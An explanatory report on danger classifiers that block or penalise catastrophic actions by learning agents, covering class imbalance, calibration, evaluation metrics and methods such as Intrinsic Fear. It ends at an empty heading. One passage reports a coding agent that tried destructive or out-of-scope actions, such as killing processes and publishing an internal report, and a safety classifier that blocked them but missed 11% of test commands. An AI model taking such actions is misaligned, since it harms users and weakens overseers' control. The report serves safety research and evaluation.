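# Danger classifiers trained on a few failures: class imbalance, calibration and missed catastrophes

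## What a danger classifier is and how it learns from failures

A danger classifier is a statistical model that estimates the probability that an agent's current situation or next action will lead to a catastrophe. The agent may be a robot, a self-driving car, a program that plays a video game or a language model that runs commands on a computer. The classifier takes the agent's observations, and sometimes its proposed action, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Engineers use that number to steer the agent away from danger while it learns, or to stop it just before it does something irreversible.

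Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At every step the agent is in some *state*, such as the position and speed of a car, and chooses an *action*, such as braking. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the *reward*. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over time. An *episode* is a run of steps from start to finish, and a *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions.

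A *catastrophe* is an outcome too harmful to learn from through repeated experience. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) defines catastrophic actions as those that are orders of magnitude worse than ordinary mistakes. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) defines them as actions that a human overseer would not tolerate even at the start of training. For example, an overseer would let a car that is learning to drive go too slowly, but would not let it hit a pedestrian.

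### Why the reward alone does not suffice

One problem with relying on a large negative reward to teach an agent to avoid catastrophes is that many training methods maximise the mean reward over a set of trial runs. *TAP* (2026), on training agents to carry out real-world tasks safely, points out that each run then has the same weight, so a rare catastrophe has little effect on the mean.

An agent can also forget a danger it has learned to avoid. Once it avoids a catastrophe, it no longer produces examples of it. Its neural network keeps training on new experience that contains no failures and gradually loses what it learned, until the agent fails again. Lipton, Gao and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, using a game with an obvious solution. A player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls to its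 death if it goes past the right-hand edge. The state is a single number, and the only actions are left and right. A standard deep reinforcement learning agent soon found a good policy, turning back near the top, but with further training it repeatedly lapsed into always walking right.

In an environment with few states, an engineer could keep a table of every action that ever led to disaster. Abel and colleagues note that the table fails when states are complex, such as camera images, because there are then infinitely many catastrophic cases and hardly any recur exactly. The system therefore needs a classifier to generalise from recorded failures to similar cases.

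### How a classifier turns examples into a score

The training data are examples with labels. A *positive* is a dangerous example, with label y = 1, and a *negative* is a safe one, with y = 0. For each example the classifier outputs a *score* q. The usual measure of how wrong the score is, the *cross-entropy loss*, is

loss = −y log q − (1 − y) log(1 − q).

For a dangerous example, only the first term counts. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a score of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. For a safe example, higher scores give higher losses. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters in small steps to reduce the average loss.

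This loss is lowest on average when the classifier's score equals the actual probability of danger. Suppose a share η of a large group of steps is dangerous, and all the steps look the same to the classifier. Then η is the *true danger probability*, the actual chance of catastrophe given what the classifier can see. If every step in the group has the score q, the average loss is −η log q − (1 − η) log(1 − q), and its derivative with respect to q is zero exactly where q = η. The score therefore settles at the true probability if the model is flexible enough and is trained on enough data with the natural mix of dangerous and safe steps. Danger classifiers seldom meet these conditions, because they have few dangerous examples to learn from and their designers usually change the mix.

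A classifier raises an alarm when its score is above a chosen *threshold*. Suppose an agent's log holds one million steps, of which 100 are dangerous. The *base rate* π, the share of all examples that are dangerous, is 0.0001, or one in 10,000. Learning agents can reach such rates. When Saunders and colleagues used a classifier to block fatal moves in the video game *Road Runner*, deaths fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. Suppose also that, at some threshold, a classifier raises an alarm on 80 of the 100 dangerous steps and on 1% of the safe ones.

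| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous steps | 80 hits | 20 misses |
| 999,900 safe steps | 9,999 false alarms | 989,901 correct passes |

The *false-negative rate* is the share of dangerous steps that raise no alarm, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of safe steps that raise an alarm, here 1%. *Precision* is the share of alarms raised by dangerous steps, here 80 of 10,079, or about 0.8%. Unlike the two error rates, precision depends on the base rate. On a test set with as many dangerous steps as safe ones, the same classifier at the same threshold would have a precision of nearly 99%.

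### Intrinsic Fear, step by step

*Intrinsic Fear*, the method Lipton and colleagues proposed to counter forgetting, shows how a danger classifier can get its labels and influence the agent with very little human help. It builds on Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm moves the estimate towards a target of r + max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the value of the best next action (ignoring any discount on later rewards). Intrinsic Fear adds a second network, the danger model, and runs as follows.

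1. The agent plays and stores its steps, as in ordinary Q-learning.
2. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last k states before it into a *danger buffer* and the earlier states of that episode into a *safe buffer*. The number k is the *fear radius*. If the episode was shorter than k steps, all its states go into the danger buffer.
3. After every turn the danger model takes one training step on a small batch, half from the danger buffer with label 1 and half from the safe buffer with label 0, using the cross-entropy loss.
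4. In the same turn the Q-network also takes a training step, towards a lowered target: r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ·q(s′), where q(s′) is the danger model's score for the new state and λ is the *fear factor*. If s′ is itself the catastrophe, the target is r − λ.
5. The fear factor starts near zero and grows in a straight line to its full value.

Training a danger classifier requires no outside knowledge except the ability to recognise a catastrophe once it has happened, so nobody has to specify in advance which states are dangerous. The network learns "dangerous" only in the sense of "within k steps of a recorded failure", so the meaning of its score depends on k.

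Lipton and colleagues found the radius k hard to choose. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, they began with a short radius. On the runs that went badly, the danger model gave high scores for exactly the last five moves before each fall, when it was too late to recover. On better runs the scores often lay between 0.1 and 0.5, which gave a gradual warning. They lengthened the radius to 20 so that ambiguous states would end up in both buffers. But an untrained agent drops the pole within 20 steps, so early in training every state counted as dangerous and learning broke down. They therefore increased the fear factor slowly, over a million steps in this task.

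The same choice comes up in recent robotics research. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) labels the states of a simulated four-legged robot by whether it fails within the next H steps, and gives dangerous states less weight the further they are from the failure. Looking 25 steps ahead, or half a second, worked best in the paper's tests. With 50 steps, the classifier was harder to train and tended to be too cautious. This method, too, keeps separate buffers and samples from them in a fixed ratio, because failures become rarer as the policy improves and the classifier would otherwise forget the old ones. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) does not use a fixed window. Its "safety critic" estimates the chance of any future failure by training each step's estimate against the next step's estimate, as Q-learning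 does with reward, and a discount limits how far back the signal travels.

With Intrinsic Fear, using k = 5 and λ = 40, every agent on the hill game stopped dying within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, ordinary Q-learning typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes, while the better runs with a danger model had a few hundred in millions of steps, even at the short radius. A simpler remedy, replaying old catastrophes to the Q-network more often, brought no improvement. The 2018 revision of the paper adds three Atari games and a theorem bounding the reward lost when the danger model is slightly wrong on average. Rewards rose in all three games, but in *Seaquest* the agent died about as often as it did without the danger model. Lipton and colleagues suspect it had found a policy that trades lives for points.

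The experiments are good evidence that a separate memory of failures counters forgetting, but weaker evidence about learning from few failures, because a simulated pole can fall hundreds of times without causing harm.

### Penalty or blocker

In Intrinsic Fear, the algorithm multiplies the score by λ and subtracts the result, as a penalty, from a quantity measured in units of reward, so the size of the score matters across its whole range. With λ = 40, a state with a score of 0.5 loses 20 points, and a state with a score of 0.0001 loses 0.004. An agent that weighs the penalty against its reward will avoid the first state and accept the second. If the score is fifty times too high, the agent gives up reward to avoid a negligible danger, and if it is fifty times too low, the agent enters dangerous states it should avoid. Sampling half of each batch from the danger buffer makes scores too high,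 because the network trains as though half of all states were dangerous. Tuning λ by trial can mask part of this error. Lipton and colleagues used a λ of 40 for the hill game and 0.5 for the Atari games, which shows how much the right factor varies between tasks.

Qu, Huang and colleagues (*SAFER*, November 2026) set the collision penalty more deliberately in a driving system. The car compares candidate manoeuvres in an internal simulation and ranks each by its predicted reward minus 50 times its predicted collision probability, averaged over the planning horizon. The researchers chose 50 so that the penalty for a certain and immediate collision roughly equals the whole return of a good manoeuvre. When a collision is less likely, the penalty is only as accurate as the predicted probability. A manoeuvre whose true collision probability is 0.01 throughout should lose half a point, but it loses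 ten if the classifier gives it a score of 0.2. The classifier is trained with a *class weight* of 20, which means the loss on each collision example counts twenty times, and this pushes scores upwards too.

Using scores to compare actions has a second hazard. In recorded driving, hard braking often comes just before a crash, so a classifier can learn that braking is dangerous. Qu and colleagues therefore add a term to the loss that penalises the classifier whenever it gives a higher score to a harder-braking version of the same manoeuvre.

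A *blocker* stops any action whose score is above a threshold, so it only needs dangerous actions to score above that threshold and safe ones below it. Halving or squaring every score doesn't change which actions it stops, as long as the threshold is changed in the same way. Saunders and colleagues trained their blocker with ordinary cross-entropy on a human overseer's decisions, then picked a threshold afterwards. They advise setting the threshold very low at first, accepting many false alarms, and then raising it until the agent can learn its task.

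The experiments also compared agents that a blocker stopped with agents that were only penalized for catastrophes. In *Pong* and *Road Runner*, the penalty exceeded the largest total reward an episode could bring, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The penalized agents still caused catastrophes at a low, steady rate. In *Pong*, this happened because the agent kept forgetting how bad a catastrophe was and had to cause one now and then to relearn it. Agents with a blocker caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders*. A blocker works regardless of what the agent has learned, whereas a penalty works by changing what the agent wants to do, and only until the agent forgets. But if the blocker fails to recognize a catastrophic action, the action goes ahead.

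Some designs lie in between. Ju and colleagues use the slope of the score to change the robot's action by the smallest amount that restores predicted safety. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) apply a learned penalty only where the score exceeds a threshold. They trained their classifier on 38 dangerous and 38 safe examples and tried thresholds from 0.25 to 0.95. At low thresholds the agent avoided danger but achieved little, and as the threshold rose it took more risks and reached its goal more often. Average reward stayed close to zero at every setting, so the experiment shows at most the direction of the trade-off.

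Blockers are now part of everyday software. In Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, a classifier checks each command or other tool call that the agent proposes and blocks those it judges destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier has stopped the agent from killing processes across some two thousand computing units inside the company, and from publishing an internal report on a public site after an upload had failed. In a test with 1,053 dangerous commands, it blocked 937 and missed 116, a false-negative rate of 11%. Human testers who saw the same commands as approval requests approved 910 of them, or 86%. Every command was dangerous, so the test does not measure false alarms or precision.

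### One hundred dangerous steps in a million

Anthropic could plant as many dangerous commands as it wanted to test, but the million-step log contains only the 100 dangerous steps that happened to occur. This creates three difficulties.

A danger classifier has few failures to learn from. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes this problem in driving, where safety-critical events are rare and scattered over a space with a great many variables, so the few on record cover almost none of it. The count of 100 dangerous steps may also overstate the amount of data. If the labels come from a fear radius of 20, those steps belong to just five catastrophes, and neighbouring steps of one crash look much alike. The effective sample size is then closer to the number of *independent failures*, or separate catastrophes.

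The classifier must also estimate tiny probabilities. Most steps in the log have a true danger probability well below one in a thousand, so even large errors are hard to detect. If 1,000 steps each carry a danger of 0.0001, the chance of seeing no catastrophe is 90%. If the danger is ten times greater, the chance is still 37%. A thousand uneventful steps therefore do little to distinguish the two cases, although a penalty should be ten times larger in the second.

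Finally, few dangerous steps are available for testing, because those used for training cannot also provide a fair test. If an engineer sets aside 20 of the 100 dangerous steps, 80 remain for training, and each miss among the 20 raises the measured false-negative rate by five percentage points. *Vehicle-Conditional Split-Conformal Calibration for Risk-Budgeted Sub-Second Proxy-Triggered Vehicle Instability Warnings*, a study of warning systems for vehicles, treats this as a basic limit on evaluating rare failures. The 999,900 safe steps allow a very precise estimate of the false-positive rate, but they provide no information about how many dangerous steps the classifier would miss.

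## Why accuracy and other averages hide missed catastrophes

*Accuracy* is the share of all steps that a classifier labels correctly. In the million-step log, a program that labels every step safe is right 999,900 times, so its accuracy is 99.99% even though it misses all 100 dangerous steps. A classifier that catches 90 of the 100 but raises a false alarm on 1% of the safe steps produces 9,999 false alarms. Its accuracy is about 99.0%, almost a full percentage point lower than that of the program that never raises an alarm.

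The reason is that accuracy weights success on each class by the size of the class:

accuracy = π × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − π) × (1 − false-positive rate).

When one step in 10,000 is dangerous (π = 0.0001), going from catching every dangerous step to catching none lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.01% lowers it by about the same amount. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the classifier's score and the outcome, also hides missed catastrophes. A classifier that scores every step as zero gets a Brier score of 0.0001, where 0 is perfect.

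Compared with "always safe", each hit adds one correct label and each false alarm removes one. A classifier is therefore more accurate than "always safe" only if it has more hits than false alarms, which means a precision above 50%. The classifier that catches 90 catastrophes has a precision of about 0.9%. To be more accurate than "always safe", it could raise at most 89 false alarms in 999,900 safe steps, but it raises 9,999. Accuracy gives a missed catastrophe and a false alarm the same weight, even though stopping 90 catastrophes may well justify 9,999 false alarms.

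The same thing happens when positives are much more common. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) built models to predict which ovarian tumours were malignant and tested them on 674 women, 140 of whom had cancer. At a threshold of 0.5, a standard model caught 31% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96% of the benign tumours, for an accuracy of about 82%. Lowering the threshold to 0.19, the share of cancers in the training data, raised the share caught to about 70%, but accuracy fell below the 79% that comes from calling every tumour benign. The trouble comes from judging a model by its accuracy at a default threshold, and the researchers conclude that rarity itself is not the problem.

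### Finley's tornado forecasts

Weather forecasters ran into this problem in 1884. John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued forecasts twice a day from March to May for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Each forecast described conditions as favourable or unfavourable to tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
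|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Within two months the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied that never forecasting a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. He called it a "serious fallacy" to treat the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult. Finley had missed 23 of the 51 tornadoes, a false-negative rate of 45%.

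Finley's forecasts were still informative. A tornado followed 28% of his warnings, compared with a base rate of 1.8%. Always forecasting "no tornado" would have been more accurate only because his 72 false alarms outnumbered his 28 hits.

Critics soon proposed better scores. Gilbert left out the 2,680 correct negatives and divided the hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, which gives 0.228. After subtracting the hits expected from random warnings, he got 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce subtracted the false-positive rate from the share of tornadoes correctly forecast, which gives 0.523. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle's formula gives 0.142, but it also gives a perfect 1 when every forecast is wrong. The same four counts thus produce scores from 0.14 to 0.97, and nobody could work out from any one score that Finley had missed 23 tornadoes.

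Even that count may be too low. Finley admitted that about 800 reporting stations were too few to cover the districts. If a tornado went unreported where he had forecast none, the forecast counted as correct.

### Balanced accuracy and F1

Machine learning uses a rescaled version of Peirce's score called *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of dangerous examples caught and the share of safe examples passed. It equals (1 + Peirce's score) / 2. The "always safe" program, which accuracy favours, gets a balanced accuracy of only 50%. The table compares four classifiers on the million-step log.

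| Classifier | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 100 | 0 | 99.99% | 50% | 0 |
| Catches 50, no false alarms | 50 | 0 | 99.995% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Catches 90, 1% false-positive rate | 10 | 9,999 | 99.0% | 94.5% | 0.018 |
| Catches 99, 10% false-positive rate | 1 | 99,990 | 90.0% | 94.5% | 0.002 |

The last two classifiers tie on balanced accuracy, although one misses ten times as many dangerous steps as the other. One percentage point is one step in the dangerous class and 9,999 steps in the safe class, so balanced accuracy treats one miss as equal to 9,999 false alarms. That ratio may be roughly right for some catastrophes, but it comes from the base rate, not from an estimate of how much harm a catastrophe does. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a guide from an Australian weather research centre, notes that rare events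 also affect Peirce's score, which moves close to the plain hit rate because correct negatives dominate the table.

*F1* combines precision with *recall*, the share of dangerous examples caught, by taking their harmonic mean. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

The F1 formula leaves out safe steps that the classifier correctly passes, so many easy safe steps cannot inflate the score. But a miss and a false alarm lower F1 equally. In the table, the classifier that misses half of the dangerous steps has by far the highest F1. A classifier that caught all 100 dangerous steps but raised 100 false alarms would have the same F1 of 0.67. F2, a variant that counts a miss as much as four false alarms, gives them 0.56 and 0.83, though even that weight is too low when a miss means a catastrophe.

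F1 also depends on how the tester sets the threshold. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classifying rare cases, sets it so that the share of examples flagged equals the share of positives in the data. In a set of credit card transactions with 0.17% fraud, it flags the top 0.17%. In the million-step log, with its 100 dangerous steps, this rule would raise exactly 100 alarms. Each false alarm would leave one dangerous step unflagged, so the number of misses would equal the number of false alarms, however little harm a false alarm does.

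Like precision, F1 changes with the base rate. The classifier that catches 90% of dangerous steps with a 1% false-positive rate has an F1 of 0.018 on the log and 0.94 on a balanced test set.

### Area under the ROC curve

Accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1 describe a classifier at one threshold. The *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* covers every threshold by plotting the share of dangerous examples caught against the false-positive rate. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous example has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. This area is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

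*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) expresses the area under the ROC curve as one minus an average over the dangerous examples. Each dangerous example contributes the share of safe examples that score higher than it does.

A few badly ranked catastrophes can have little effect on the area under the ROC curve when many others are ranked well. Suppose 90 of the 100 dangerous steps score above every safe step, and the other ten score above only half of the safe steps. The average share of safe steps that outscore a dangerous step is then 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the area is 0.95, which most readers would call excellent. But the classifier misses all ten at any practical threshold, because catching them would mean raising an alarm on half of all safe steps, about 500,000.

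You can't tell from the area under the curve how many cases a model will miss at a given threshold. The ovarian cancer models had an area of about 0.8 whether they caught 31% of the cancers or more than twice as many, because the area depends only on how a model ranks cases, and moving the threshold doesn't change the ranking.

### The dispute over precision-recall curves

Many researchers prefer the *precision-recall curve* when positives are rare. It plots precision against recall at every threshold. The area under it is roughly the average precision across the thresholds that just catch each dangerous example. A random ranking gives an area equal to the base rate, which is 0.0001 in the log.

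When positives are rare, a ROC curve can hide how many of a classifier's alarms are false. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) simulates a classifier that catches 500 of 1,000 positives with a false-positive rate of 16%. Among 1,000 negatives, it raises 160 false alarms, and about three quarters of its alarms are correct. Among 10,000 negatives, it raises 1,600 false alarms, and only about a quarter of its alarms are correct. The ROC curve is identical in both cases. The paper also tests five gene-finding programs on worm data with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. The program with the highest ROC area, 0.886, had a precision-recall area of only 0.054. The best precision-recall area, 0.106, belonged to a program whose ROC area was 0.772.

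*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) and *VAE-Inf* still give this advice. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) also rejects the ROC area, because a small false-positive rate can still mean many false alarms. But it rejects the precision-recall area too, because it aims to catch as many positives as possible while capping the share of alarms that are false.

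McDermott and colleagues dispute the general claim. They prove that the ROC area and the precision-recall area differ in the weight they give to mistakes at different scores. Swapping a safe example with the dangerous one ranked just below it raises the ROC area by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the precision-recall area more near the top. In the million-step log, making this swap between first and second place raises the precision-recall area by 0.005. If the lowest-ranked dangerous step is in 500,000th place, moving it up one place raises that area by less than a billionth as much.

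This matters for catastrophes because the dangerous steps that a classifier misses are the ones with low scores. Suppose an engineer improves the classifier with ten badly ranked dangerous steps, so that those ten now score above 99% of the safe steps instead of half. The classifier could then catch all 100 dangerous steps at a false-positive rate of 1%. The ROC area rises from 0.95 to 0.999, but the precision-recall area rises only from 0.900 to 0.901. McDermott and colleagues recommend the ROC area where misses are the more serious mistake, as in cancer screening, and the precision-recall area where false alarms are more serious, as in choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

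In Saito and Rehmsmeier's simulations, two classifiers have the same ROC area of 0.8, but the one with fewer negatives among its top scores has the higher precision-recall area. The score distributions they used imply that this classifier catches half of the positives at a false-positive rate of 6%, while the other needs 16%. To catch 90% of the positives, however, the first needs a rate of 66% and the second needs only 44%. The classifier with the lower precision-recall area is therefore the better choice when the goal is to miss as few positives as possible.

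McDermott and colleagues also prove that the precision-recall area can favour groups with a higher base rate. If one group's base rate is low enough, and the classifier is calibrated on that group, the single correction to the ranking that most improves precision-recall area is entirely within the other group. They simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly picked the best of several random changes to the ranking. Picking by precision-recall area made the ranking worse in the 1% group, while picking by ROC area improved it in both groups. On real data, where the base rates were closer, the effect was weaker and the results were mixed. For a danger classifier, the groups could be failure types, and pooling them could hide a lack of progress on the rare ones.

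Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply to Saito and Rehmsmeier from another direction. In their simulations, the ROC area of a given classifier stayed constant as the share of positives went from 50% to 1%, while its precision-recall area changed drastically. They point out that anyone who knows the base rate can work out precision from a point on the ROC curve:

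precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate).

Readers can therefore calculate precision from the ROC curve if they also know the failure rate. For users who care most about the highest scores, Richardson and colleagues suggest measuring the ROC area only up to some maximum false-positive rate, such as 10%. In the million-step log, a 10% limit would still allow 99,990 false alarms, so a danger classifier would usually need a much lower limit.

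McDermott and colleagues are right that rarity alone is no reason to prefer the area under the precision-recall curve to the area under the ROC curve, and their case is strongest where misses do serious harm. But their advice assumes that the user can handle the false alarms that a low threshold produces. If a person must review every alarm, a false-positive rate of 10% may be too high, and nine tenths of the ROC curve's width covers rates even higher than that. Both areas average over thresholds that nobody would use. An engineer who can handle 1,000 false alarms per million steps learns more from the number of catastrophes missed at the threshold that produces that many.

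The precision-recall area (AUPRC) can also vary with the software used to calculate it. *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* examined ten popular programs, which had been used in over 3,000 published studies. The programs ranked classifiers differently, and some gave values that were too high.

### What Intrinsic Fear's theorem promises

An average can hide misses in a proof too. In their theorem on Intrinsic Fear, Lipton and colleagues compare an agent that learns with an imperfect danger model with an agent that learns with a perfect one, and bound the difference in their average return. If both agents discount future rewards equally, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

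lost return per step ≤ C × λ × (V + log(1/δ)) / N.

Here C is a constant, λ is the fear factor and N is the number of training examples. V is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. As N grows, the loss shrinks to zero.

The proof first compares the two danger models' penalties in a single state. The penalties differ only if the models label that state differently, and then by λ. Adding up these differences over the agent's future shows that the lost return is at most about λ times the share of visited states that the imperfect model labels wrongly. A result from learning theory bounds that share by 3,200 × (V + log(1/δ)) / N.

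The share of wrongly labelled states is one minus accuracy, averaged over the states the agent visits. A danger model that never predicts danger is wrong only on the dangerous states, so its error equals their frequency. If that frequency is 0.0001 and λ = 40, the guarantee limits the lost return to about 0.004 per step, up to a small constant factor, where rewards range from 0 to 1. This limit is small even though the model misses every catastrophe.

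Dangerous states can be rare even when the agent dies in every episode. With a fear radius of five, an agent that dies at the end of each 50,000-step episode spends five of those steps, or one in 10,000, in danger.

The return in the theorem includes a penalty of λ for entering truly dangerous states, but an agent can offset that penalty by earning more reward elsewhere. A small loss of return can therefore come with more catastrophes.

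A bound on the average error can limit misses if it is tight enough. Since missed dangerous states are part of the total error, the false-negative rate is at most the error divided by the frequency of danger. To guarantee a false-negative rate below 10% when the frequency is 0.0001, the error must be below 0.00001. For a simple linear classifier on the four variables of Cart-Pole, V is 5. With δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 256 million examples to guarantee an error as low as that of "always safe", and ten times as many to guarantee that the classifier catches 90% of dangerous states. Real classifiers may need far fewer examples than this worst-case bound requires, but the evidence that they catch dangerous states then has to come from tests.

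The theorem's assumptions also differ from the algorithm in several ways:

- It assumes yes-or-no labels and the classifier with the fewest errors on the training examples. The actual danger model outputs probabilities and trains on the cross-entropy loss.
- An error that shrinks in proportion to 1/N normally requires that some classifier in the family makes no mistakes at all. The theorem does not list this as a condition.
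- The examples must come from the states that the agent will visit. But the agent's behaviour changes as the danger model learns. In an appendix, Lipton and colleagues add a term for the change in visited states between updates. It is small only if behaviour changes slowly.
- The algorithm trains on half-and-half batches. An error of 1% on such a mix would limit the false-negative rate to 2% on states like those in the buffer. That says far more about misses than the average in the theorem, which the proof takes over the natural mix.

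The theorem addresses the worry that a faulty danger model will make the agent lose much of its reward, but it sets no useful limit on how many catastrophes the model misses.

### A hazard critic with separate error rates

A study of *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded data without acting in the world, shows what separate error rates can reveal. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) train a "hazard critic" to estimate the worst future violation of a safety rule after a given action. At each step, their system generates 16 candidate actions, discards those the critic classifies as unsafe and takes the one with the highest expected reward among the rest. If none remain, it takes the candidate with the lowest estimated hazard.

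The standard benchmark penalizes violations and counts an agent as safe if its average penalty per episode stays within a limit. The system passed on every task. Its average penalty was 58% of the limit on DroneRun, where it steers a simulated drone, and 76% on AntCircle, where it controls a four-legged robot.

Keswani and colleagues then compared the critic's verdict on each action the system took with what happened later in the episode. They treat safe steps as positive, so their "false-positive rate" is the share of unsafe steps that the critic passed. That share is the false-negative rate in this report, and the table gives their figures in this report's terms.

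| Task | Steps | False-negative rate (unsafe steps passed) | False-positive rate (safe steps flagged) | Share of passed steps that were safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DroneRun | 4,000 | 25.7% | 32.4% | 94.4% |
| CarCircle | 6,000 | 12.5% | 21.9% | 97.0% |
| AntCircle | 9,333 | 22.1% | 31.2% | 89.7% |
| AntVelocity | 20,000 | undefined | 9.2% | 100% |
| SwimmerVelocity | 20,000 | undefined | 20.3% | 100% |

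On DroneRun, the critic passed about a quarter of the steps that preceded a violation, although 94.4% of the steps it passed were safe. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the critic misclassifies a "non-negligible fraction" of unsafe actions, and that their method therefore does not guarantee safety at each step.

The choice of which class to call positive can make misses even harder to notice. The rates in the table imply that 13% to 26% of steps were unsafe on the three tasks with violations, whereas only 0.01% are dangerous in the million-step log. A critic with DroneRun's error rates would pass about 26 of the log's 100 dangerous steps. If safe steps are the positives, its precision would still be 99.996%, because that share of the steps it passed would be safe. F1 also depends on the choice. On the same log, "always safe" scores 0 when danger is the positive class and 0.99995 when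 safety is. Balanced accuracy and the ROC area are the same either way.

These error rates describe the whole system, and how much the critic contributes to them is uncertain. Keswani and colleagues label a step unsafe if any violation follows in the same episode, so a harmless action can count as unsafe because of a later mistake. The system also selects actions that the critic rates as safe, so an unsafe action is more likely to be carried out if the critic misclassifies it.

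On AntVelocity and SwimmerVelocity, the false-negative rate is undefined because no violations occurred in the 20,000 steps of each test. This reflects well on the agent, but it leaves no dangerous steps on which to judge the critic.

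## How much a few failures can teach a classifier

A simple danger classifier could learn almost as much from the million-step log if an engineer deleted 99% of the safe steps, leaving 10,000 safe steps and 100 dangerous ones. Deleting half of the dangerous steps would hurt the classifier far more. Statisticians have worked out how much each kind of example contributes to fitting *logistic regression*, one of the simplest classifiers that output a probability.

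Logistic regression works with *odds*, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. It describes each step by numbers called features and combines them in a sum:

log-odds of danger = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

The intercept α sets the overall level of danger, and each slope β measures how strongly its feature raises or lowers that level. The score q is the log-odds converted to a probability. Most neural network classifiers end in a layer of the same form that takes its features from the earlier layers.

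### Why the number of positives sets the limit

Take a single yes-or-no feature, such as whether an obstacle is close. Suppose an obstacle is close in 50 of the 100 dangerous steps and in 10% of the safe ones. The odds of a close obstacle are 1 to 1 among dangerous steps and 1 to 9 among safe steps. The fitted slope is the log of the ratio between them, log 9, or about 2.2. Runge (2017), in *The Limit Imbalanced Logistic Regression by Binary Predictors*, derives a formula for the variance of such slopes. With one feature, it adds up one over each of the four counts:

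variance = 1/50 + 1/50 + 1/99,990 + 1/899,910 ≈ 0.04.

Almost all of the variance comes from the two dangerous counts. The square root of the variance is the *standard error*, the typical size of the error due to chance. The table shows how the standard error changes with the number of steps of each kind in the log.

| Dangerous steps | Safe steps | Variance | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
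| 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0400 | 0.200 |
| 100 | 999,900 | 0.0400 | 0.200 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.0411 | 0.203 |
| 100 | 500 | 0.0622 | 0.249 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.1511 | 0.389 |
| 400 | 999,600 | 0.0100 | 0.100 |

A log of 100 million steps with 100 dangerous ones doesn't let an engineer estimate the slope more precisely than a log of one million steps with 100 dangerous ones. The longer log only shows that danger is rarer, at one step in a million. To halve the error, the engineer needs four times as many failures. Runge's simulations with five yes-or-no features show the same pattern. One slope had a standard error of 0.47 in data sets of 1,000 examples with about 123 positives, and 0.53 in data sets of 100,000 examples with about 95 positives.

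Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proves the general result. Textbook theory usually holds the base rate fixed, so that positives and negatives grow together. Wang lets the base rate fall towards zero as the data set grows, but slowly enough that the number of positives, n₁, keeps rising. The slopes stay fixed. A feature can therefore multiply the danger without making it common, in the way that phoning at the wheel makes a crash more likely but still unlikely. If the examples are independent, the model has the right form and the features do not take extreme values too often, then

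√n₁ × (estimate − true value) → a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance V.

V depends on how the features vary and how strongly they predict danger, but not on the size of the data set. The typical error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n₁. Wang checked this on simulated data sets that grew from 1,000 examples to a million, while the average number of positives rose only from 20 to 160. The typical error in the slope fell from about 0.25 to 0.08, a factor of three. If it had shrunk with the square root of the total number of examples, it would have fallen by a factor of about 30.

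King and Zeng's earlier paper on predicting wars, *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001), explains why positives add more information than negatives. In logistic regression, an example with danger probability p adds information in proportion to p(1 − p). An example with p = 0.1 adds 0.09, about 900 times as much as one with p = 0.0001. If the features predict danger at all, positives tend to have higher p.

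### Discarding safe steps and copying dangerous ones

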